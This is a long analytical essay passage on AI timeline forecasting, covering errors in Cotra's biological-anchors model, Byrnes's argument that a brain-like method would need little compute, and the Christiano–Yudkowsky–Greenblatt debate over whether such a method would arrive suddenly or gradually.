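Mark Xu, replying to a similar objection, suggested that each algorithm keeps improving over some range of compute, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Chess partly supports this. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a much later one. The newer software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while newer hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by much more than a factor of 1,000. But Christiano added that the old software could hardly have reached the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware. Cheaper hardware therefore explains most of the cost saving at the old standard, but reaching the new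 one required better algorithms.

### Could the estimate still set a latest plausible date?

*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Karnofsky, mainly defended Cotra's calculation as a way to help set a soft upper bound. The calculation estimates when an expensive, brute-force method will become affordable. Transformative AI should probably arrive by then, unless that method does not work or something other than compute holds it back. Karnofsky accepted that developers would almost certainly use some other approach. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He argued that by 2060 developers would have enough compute for enormous training runs and would have had forty years to solve other problems.

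Yudkowsky answered that an upper bound on the compute required exists only if the brute-force method can produce human-level intelligence at all. He suspected it could not. He expected progress to stall not very far beyond GPT-3 if developers scaled up the exact GPT design with the training techniques of the time.

He raised a difficulty with his own position in the dialogue. If the method might not work with any amount of compute, Cotra's date could be too early as easily as too late, yet he had also said it was predictably too late. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this complaint and separated the two claims. He thought the biological estimate was very little evidence about the date, and he believed, independently of it, that AGI would come sooner.

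He held that view partly because knowledge accumulates. Researchers look for the most efficient way to reach a goal, and thirty years is long enough for a heavily studied field to change its methods. Moravec's forecast shows the limits of this argument, because the new paradigm needed more compute than he had allowed for, and the date he had predicted passed without AGI.

Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT could probably work. He also saw no strong reason to expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He was also more generous to Moravec, arguing that if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of about 2010 would still have been much better than the common view that AGI was far off.

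Yudkowsky's guess that progress would stall now looks wrong, at least in its simplest form. The best score among non-reasoning models on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 11 points between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and February 2025. This is not a strict test of his guess, because these models did not use exactly the GPT-3 design and training methods. It also does not show that scaling that design would be enough for AGI.

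### Where the numbers were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander returned to the forecast and found that many of its premises had held up well. Spending on large data centres had driven progress, better algorithms had acted roughly like a multiplier on compute, and scaling laws had mostly continued to hold. But he judged Cotra's date about twenty years too late, because most current forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

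Alexander explained the error using John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had extended Cotra's approach in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumed growth rates with data and projections from Epoch AI. The figure of 2.8 below is the assumed growth in effective compute divided by the assumed growth in efficiency.

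| Yearly growth in | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the difference in effective compute. Alexander describes the distance from 2020 systems to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would cover that distance by about 2042. Correcting only the growth in physical compute moves the date to 2038, correcting only the efficiency rate moves it to 2033, and correcting both moves it to about 2032. Davidson's full model gave 2030 when Crox entered Epoch AI's figures.

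Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow. After 2025, her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms together imply only about 2.4-fold growth a year. Alexander praises her spending forecast, which was good for the first five years. But she expected budgets to grow about 1.4-fold a year after 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, her spending assumption will account for more of the error.

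Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on the study that found a 44-fold efficiency gain in matching AlexNet, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. That adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the efficiency error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from using AlexNet as a guide to frontier AI. According to Alexander, later research found much slower gains on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

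Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 may count some of the transformer's advantage twice, because the higher rate includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers and Cotra was already starting from the transformers of 2020. The corrected date of 2030 is therefore less certain than it looks, although most estimates of efficiency growth since 2023 are well above threefold a year.

### Were reasoning models the new paradigm?

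Alexander identifies one break in the trend after Cotra's report, when time horizons began to grow faster around 2024 with reasoning models. He does not think it was the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind, and he considers it too small to matter much on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics of his review replied that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, so training compute no longer determines ability in the same way. They pointed out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations typically used a hundred times as much as the one before. In their view, reasoning explains a large part of recent progress that a forecast based on training compute would have missed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025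 so far)* (2025) similarly concluded that GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

Cotra's model had no separate input for compute per answer, as critics rightly say, but the measured gain from reasoning is too small to explain most of her error. The initial tenfold gain covers only one of the twelve orders of magnitude, which saves about one year. Even by June 2026, the best reasoning models were less than three years ahead of the older trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

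Reasoning models could still affect the date of AGI much more, because they have also been improving faster than earlier models did. Suppose AGI corresponded to an invented score of 204 on that index. AI would reach it in 2029 at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year, or in 2036 at the older rate of 6. Some current forecasts of early AGI rely on the faster trend, so reasoning models have probably influenced opinion about Cotra's error more than the one-year saving suggests.

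However, forecasters did not need reasoning models to conclude that Cotra's date was too late. The efficiency rate of 3.0 comes from pretraining before such models existed, and it accounts for most of the change from 2043 to 2030. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra had also moved her own median to about 2040, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast AI progress.

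### What was wrong with the framework

Part of the fault lay in how Cotra's model handled uncertainty. It allowed the compute requirement to vary by many orders of magnitude but, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out, it used fixed values for important growth rates. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Using a range for the efficiency growth rate would have made early dates more likely without anyone having to predict a new method.

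The anchors are harder to judge. Alexander thinks the most plausible one is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He finds that using it alone would barely change the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. His critics reply that the estimates in between are no more reliable just because two absurd ones cancel out. They also doubt that nematodes' computation, which dominates the evolution anchor, is relevant to how people will build AI.

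Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's forecast because its median was 32 years away, and he cited Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away. If forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable, correcting one assumption later does not show that the method was sound. But Cotra had little freedom in choosing evidence on efficiency, because she knew of only two systematic studies, and both pointed to progress well below threefold a year.

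Reasoning models seem to explain one to three years of the roughly twenty-year error so far. Most of the rest is explained by efficiency and compute growing faster than the forecast assumed. This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the largest mistake was about knowledge of algorithms, which he had said was very hard to measure. He also expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, which now looks like the better judgement. But researchers later measured the growth in efficiency well enough to correct the model, and the correction did not require a new paradigm.

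The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but those could be wrong too. The model still depends on Cotra's estimates of how much compute AGI requires, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI.

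## Why think a new method would need far less compute?

Cotra started from the brain's computing speed, and most of her estimates for training a transformative AI are 10³⁰ FLOP or more. Steven Byrnes also started from the brain, but he expects a future method to need only about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Developers were already training models on that scale in 2023. If he is right, developers already have enough compute, and the date of AGI depends on when somebody finds the method.

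### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" which language models lack. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a general learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.
2. The genome has to specify that algorithm, so it cannot be very complicated.
3. Different learning algorithms turn compute into ability at different rates.
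4. Today's scaling curves therefore say nothing about how much compute the next paradigm will need.

Byrnes's figures are personal guesses and do not follow from these steps. He bases them largely on his views about what the brain computes, and he does not defend them in the essay. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip, the type of processor most AI runs on) could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. His baseline is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP.

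The two guesses agree only loosely. The RTX 4090, Byrnes's example of a gaming GPU, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so it would need more than seven years to do 2 × 10²² operations. With less precise arithmetic, it might run about ten times as fast and finish in eight months. Byrnes says that training on a single such chip might take "many months". He expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks, which is still cheap enough for tens of thousands of groups around the world.

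### What the cortex and the genome show

The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes believes it is more or less uniform and starts life with random connections, so that the same algorithm learns vision, language and movement. He notes that people invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, though none has much to do with survival on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but no simulation based on them has had any practical use.

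Some of this is open to dispute, including how uniform the cortex is. But the existence proof does not require a uniform cortex. The brain as a whole learns to do these things, so some algorithm can. This does not show whether people can discover such an algorithm soon or whether it would run efficiently on computer chips.

The human genome is large enough to encode plenty of specialised brain machinery tuned by evolution, though not everything an adult knows. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds no more than 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. This is too little to specify each of the at least 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, in an adult brain, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. But 750 megabytes is still far more than the code needed to define a machine learning training run, which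 can be a few hundred lines.

Byrnes accepts that some machinery of this kind exists but thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce what matters by trial and error. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model. He adds that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, although researchers needed many years to develop it. Language models also show that an algorithm can be simple to describe and still take a great deal of compute to train.

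### What a different curve would mean

Byrnes supports his claim about different curves with a 2020 graph in which LSTMs and transformers follow separate scaling laws. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the advantage of transformers grew with compute, and according to Forethought, so did the gains from many other pretraining improvements. These improvements made large training runs more worthwhile, whereas Byrnes expects the next method to make them unnecessary.

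A change of algorithm could also raise the compute required, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec had expected. So the differences between curves are a good reason to be unsure how much compute the next paradigm will need, but no reason to expect it to need little.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes calls the history of language models fairly weak evidence about a later paradigm. He expects that paradigm not to depend on training data for its abilities, and to need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster. That is a fair reason not to rely on the transformer as a precedent. But it assumes the low compute requirement, so support for his compute estimate has to come from evidence about the brain.

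### How much does the brain compute?

The most detailed estimate of the brain's computing power is still the one that Cotra used. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The method he trusts most is based on counting the electrical signals, or "spikes", that arrive at synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

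Byrnes adjusts this downwards in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per event are better guesses, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He would then divide by another large factor, perhaps 100, because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes far more work. Byrnes doesn't justify the figure of 100, but it leads him to treat 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit. Yudkowsky likewise argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a mind could use fewer operations than the brain does.

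Other evidence suggests higher figures. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up to the whole brain, suggest 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and one very detailed model of a neuron could imply 10²¹. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warns that none of the methods is robust, because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living, behaving animal. In January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ for AGI after five years of refinement, which is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit.

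A gaming GPU is limited by its memory as well as its arithmetic speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. It also has far less than 100 gigabytes of memory. These limits might not matter much if, as Byrnes suspects, a brain uses only a small part of its knowledge in any one thought.

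A more awkward problem, raised in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that the chip reaches its top speed only on dense arithmetic, multiplying whole blocks of numbers together, while very few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. The blogger Jacob Cannell has argued that, because of memory, training would take around 1,000 GPUs rather than one.

Byrnes put the chance that a single RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at 75%, given three years of further work after the method had become widely known. His estimate excludes the compute needed to train it. He thought that if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. In that case, the new paradigm would still need large data centres.

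### From running a brain to training one

Byrnes's main disagreement with Cotra is about training. He points out that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that "different algorithms are different".

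The total for a human upbringing is easy to work out, since twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 20 years (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4's training | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | about 1/3,200 | 2.4 years |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | about 1/320 | 24 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | about 1/32 | 240 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 3 times | 24,000 years |

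Throughout Carlsmith's main range, a human upbringing takes less computation than today's largest training runs, which use about 10²⁶ FLOP. This supports a modest version of Byrnes's claim, that a method as efficient as the brain would need no more compute than developers already have. Training on a single gaming GPU would be feasible only under much more favourable assumptions, since at Carlsmith's central figure one chip would need more than two centuries to perform the computation of a human upbringing.

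Early versions of a method are also likely to waste compute. Greenblatt expects AI to go through a stage at which matching top human experts takes 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times GPT-4's training compute. Byrnes thinks researchers would fix the worst inefficiencies early, while the method was still obscure, because they wouldn't want to wait a year for a training run.

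### What evolution supplied

The table leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure, a learning rule and a set of drives, and natural selection produced all of these over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimated that repeating that process would take 10⁴¹ FLOP. Low running compute therefore implies low training compute only if researchers can get what evolution supplied without repeating the process.

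Engineers may well be able to recreate innate drives, since they do not have to search blindly and some of the drives look simple. Programs rewarded for finding novelty have beaten a standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some in which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a detailed reply to Byrnes, accepts that curiosity may be easy to rediscover, but argues that drives more closely fitted to the environment in which people evolved would take computation to recreate. Nobody knows how much of human intelligence depends on these more closely fitted drives.

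### Does learning from little data mean learning cheaply?

People learn from far less language than AI models do. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the largest openly documented training sets contain up to 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), several hundred thousand times as many. People often cite this gap as evidence that a much better algorithm exists. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap has other explanations, and that the ways to close it usually require more compute.

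One explanation for how quickly people learn is prior knowledge. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and keys, players took over twenty minutes. Children also learn from much more than words. By the post's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text dataset contains.

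Another possible explanation is that brains learn by imagining. EfficientZero V2, a program that predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. To do this, it used a lot of computation for every moment of real experience. It often failed badly on games that needed long exploration, scoring 100 points on one where people score about 70,000.

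The post also cites the brain's size. Larger networks need less data to reach the same error, and the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models. But under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, size explains very little. If a network with 10 trillion weights trains on 40 trillion pieces of text, even an infinitely large network would need nearly half as much text to match it. Size could explain far more only if the brain follows a different law, which is close to what Byrnes believes.

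Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even those who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of sensory data cannot be central to intelligence. He also doubts that imagination adds much, since a person replaying a memory is paying less attention to the world. He conceded that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together", though he thinks it is wrong. He said his main reason for expecting low compute was his estimate of how much computation the brain does, rather than data efficiency.

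If the brain makes up for scarce data with its size, or by replaying memories, that work is already included in its 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The post shows that known techniques for learning from less data tend to use more compute, and it concludes that training AGI would take at least 1,000 times what the best consumer GPU can offer. That forecast is reasonable for systems built from known techniques, but it is much weaker evidence about an algorithm nobody has found, because the brain's total compute is the same however it learns.

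### Would someone have found it already?

A method this powerful would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have not proved it despite a $1 million prize, but he suggests that the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

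The comparison needs revising because the hypothesis now has a proof. Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

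In one respect this strengthens Byrnes's point. The problem had a solution, and 167 years of failure were no evidence against one. There was also little warning that a solution was near. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. Claude had tried to prove it but had only improved a related result.

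The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not support the hope of an elegant answer. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages. The length of the Lean code is weaker evidence, since Claude needed 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a much shorter human proof. Somebody may yet find a short proof, but for now the example shows that a famous problem can have a solution that is both hard to find and extremely complicated, and a learning algorithm might be like that too.

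MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) also describes Alpöge as guiding the search and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Byrnes had expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software. If they can now contribute ideas of this kind, human researchers' failure to find a better learning algorithm is less reason to think the search will stay slow. The parallel is imperfect, because mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis exactly and a computer could check the answer, while nobody has defined a core of intelligence that exactly. But if Byrnes is right about compute, testing candidates would at least require little of it.

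### Can language models get there first?

Byrnes also claims that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, though he says he does not argue for this in the essay. This is separate from the claim that a new method would need far less compute. Such a method could exist even if language models reached AGI first, and if language models failed, their successor might still need a lot of compute.

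Byrnes's description of language models' limits has held up poorly in mathematics. He wrote that imitating human text quickly gives the models powerful abilities but naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries the same $1 million prize as the Riemann hypothesis. No training text contained an answer to either problem. Reinforcement learning may have taken the models past the limits of imitation, but Byrnes had expected that kind of training to fall short too.

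However, the test he proposed was whether language models could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention, which he doubted they could ever do. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a program like Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid, and business decisions can't be checked that way. People also chose the mathematical problems, and Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

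The work on Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to what Byrnes had in mind, because it was a long project with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The project had a fixed goal and an existing proof to follow, so it was still much easier to specify than building a company. But it makes a permanent limit on language models less plausible than it was in June 2025. It doesn't affect the case for an algorithm that needs less compute, because that case is based on the brain.

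## Would a new method arrive suddenly or join the existing trend?

Even a method that needed very little compute might give years of warning if its early versions were weak or expensive. Byrnes expects almost no warning. If he is right, forecasters would have very little to measure until the method was nearly complete. Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Byrnes, expects weaker and costlier versions to come first, as they have with most technologies. Forecasters could then measure the method's progress and revise the date they predict.

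### Why a method might look useless until it is nearly finished

Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a new method's first impressive result to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models make the same progress after millions of person-years of research. He expects the step to take at most two years of calendar time. It might happen within a week, because a single training run could produce both the first impressive result and superintelligence.

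Byrnes's estimate leaves out the work of inventing the method, which he does not expect to be easy. He also counts a system as "impressive" only if it does something like contribute to AI research or open up a large new market. The new method would get little attention until it did things that language models cannot. He thinks that until then it would resemble probabilistic programming today, a specialist approach to AI that wins on a few tests and has some enthusiastic supporters but is ignored by most people.

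Byrnes expects this long obscurity because a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, rather than learn by imitating human text as language models do. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, after which it needed very little more to go far beyond that level.

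Byrnes argues that anything that stopped a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming impressive in the first place. Once it was impressive, developers could make the network larger, run it faster, or let copies share what they had learned. Progress would be gradual only if something held the system back at this stage for years, and Byrnes cannot see what would. If developers got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He therefore expects a sudden arrival even if AI does not help to improve itself.

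Byrnes's upper figure of thirty person-years is about 60,000 working hours. A thousand AI agents working round the clock at human speed would finish in two and a half days, if they could divide up the work and did not have to wait for experiments. Even if the figure were a hundred times too low, they would need only about eight months. A larger research gap would therefore not guarantee a slow arrival, though Byrnes does not rely on this argument because he expects language models to remain ordinary research tools.

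### Worse versions usually come first

Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her forecast, made the general case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. His argument, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that if somebody can build a remarkable thing this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly less remarkable version last year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, and Christiano expected it to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

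His argument depends on people wanting to make money. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and earned six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument at length, and Christiano added a version about compute, saying that for almost all tasks, people first succeed by using a lot of compute and later learn to manage with less. Go fits this pattern. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (Jang, 2026), the open-source program KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong player from scratch by a factor of 40 in 2020, several years after DeepMind had shown that such training was possible.

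Yudkowsky replied that a technology can have predecessors that hardly matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but none of them flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. A nuclear reaction grows or shrinks depending on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Over 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while an average of 1.001 makes it grow about 22,000-fold. A reactor almost identical to a working one can therefore be useless, and Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold.

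Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have not got a tenth of the way to a space programme. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful. This is a good reason to expect AI to follow a different path, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of new abilities.

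Christiano's account works best for technologies that already attract a lot of money. He accepted that neglected technologies are easier to improve than well-funded ones, and that this helps explain AlphaGo, since few people had spent much on Go before DeepMind. He expected heavy spending on all the technologies relevant to advanced AI. But a brain-like method that only a few researchers were pursuing would be neglected in the same way Go was, however much companies spent on language models.

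Progress can also be gradual inside a company but look sudden from outside. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that this happened with AlphaGo. Byrnes thinks it would happen again, because developers using a cheap method would be under little pressure to earn money from early versions, and their engineers would gain more by improving the system than by selling it.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano said that everything depends on whether somebody builds the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. His example was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, which he considered almost useless at the time. Coding systems have since improved roughly as he predicted, though faster since 2024. But they learned largely by imitation, so we can't infer from their history whether a method that doesn't use imitation would also improve gradually.

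### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt applied Christiano's argument to the brain-like method. He expects that researchers will not find its most efficient form straight away, that they will combine early versions with language models or other techniques, and that the method will first become useful on a very large cluster of chips. He thinks somebody will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

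This gives him an answer to Byrnes's question about what would slow things down. He expects early systems to be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Closing that gap would take a little over six years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or three years if they became ten times as efficient each year, the rate that Epoch AI now estimates.

He also questions how much AlphaZero helps Byrnes's case. Programs took many years to cross the range of human skill in both chess and Go, and systems that used human games or rules of thumb got fairly close to the best human players. Even a program that learns by playing against itself needs a measurable amount of compute to cross that range.

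Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations. A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players. In a population of 100,000 to a million Go players, he puts the best at about 4.5 standard deviations above the median, and a "strongly superhuman" program at 7.5. Getting from a skilled player to that program therefore means gaining 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* of them, the total increase needed is

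10^(5.5/*s*).

Greenblatt estimates *s* at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero and concludes that the whole step would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. The formula gives 24 to 560 times. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he suggests that *s* is only about 1.2 for AI systems that already match top professionals. The table shows how much difference this makes if one rate holds over the whole range.

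| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Increase in compute needed | Years at tenfold growth | Years at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (AI near top professionals) | 38,000× | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 (AlphaZero, low estimate) | 560× | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 (AlphaZero, high estimate) | 24× | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 (human brain size, high estimate) | 8× | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The figure of 1.2 comes partly from exams, on which GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The figure of 6 comes from the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. A brain 12% larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and about twenty such increases make a brain ten times as large. Greenblatt gives this less weight than the record of machine learning. The brain comparison might be more relevant for a method that works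 like a brain, but it requires extrapolating from small differences between people to brains far larger than any human's.

The estimates for Go are also rough. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best. That took only about a day and less than tripled the run's total compute, which sounds like what Byrnes predicts. But Greenblatt warns that a single run can make progress look too fast, because of how training is scheduled and because a different network size might have suited the earlier stage better. DeepMind's final version used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two levels.

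The Go example shows that crossing the human range takes extra compute. The time this adds depends on whether developers already have that compute, so the example does not show that the crossing must take years.

### Byrnes's answers

Another participant supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works in small steps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty, researchers who had found only some of them might build an AI that was very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Someone else replied that the order of discovery could matter. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

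Byrnes answered that partial versions may well exist but would not count as impressive. A rat's brain is useful to a rat, but a program with a rat's abilities could not compete with a language model.

This defence has a drawback. If "impressive" means doing what language models cannot, the standard rises as language models improve. A method that became impressive only by overtaking a very capable language model would need little further work to reach superintelligence, because it would already be close. It would arrive suddenly, but in a world that already had very capable AI.

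Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo, though he calls the comparison imperfect. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and a successor would then beat the best people over a year or two with vast computing resources. That is very different from one small group surprising an unprepared world.

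They also disagree about whether developers could use imitation to make early versions useful. Byrnes thinks it would get in the way, just as automatically repeating what others said in the same situation would hinder a person's understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if the brain has no equivalent. He suggests 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best data available. Developers would have a strong financial reason to try this, so Greenblatt seems more likely to be right, although nobody can test his view before the method exists.

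In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says he thinks that researchers who adopt a new idea in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency it allows, unless the paradigm changes again. One of his examples is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips.

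By that estimate, seven years of work on algorithms and software made training only 12.5 times cheaper. This supports Byrnes if the first impressive version of a new method is already close to its best efficiency. If it starts out 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, the same figures suggest a long wait, because researchers found improvements slowly even in a well-funded field.

### Would a successor start where language models stop?

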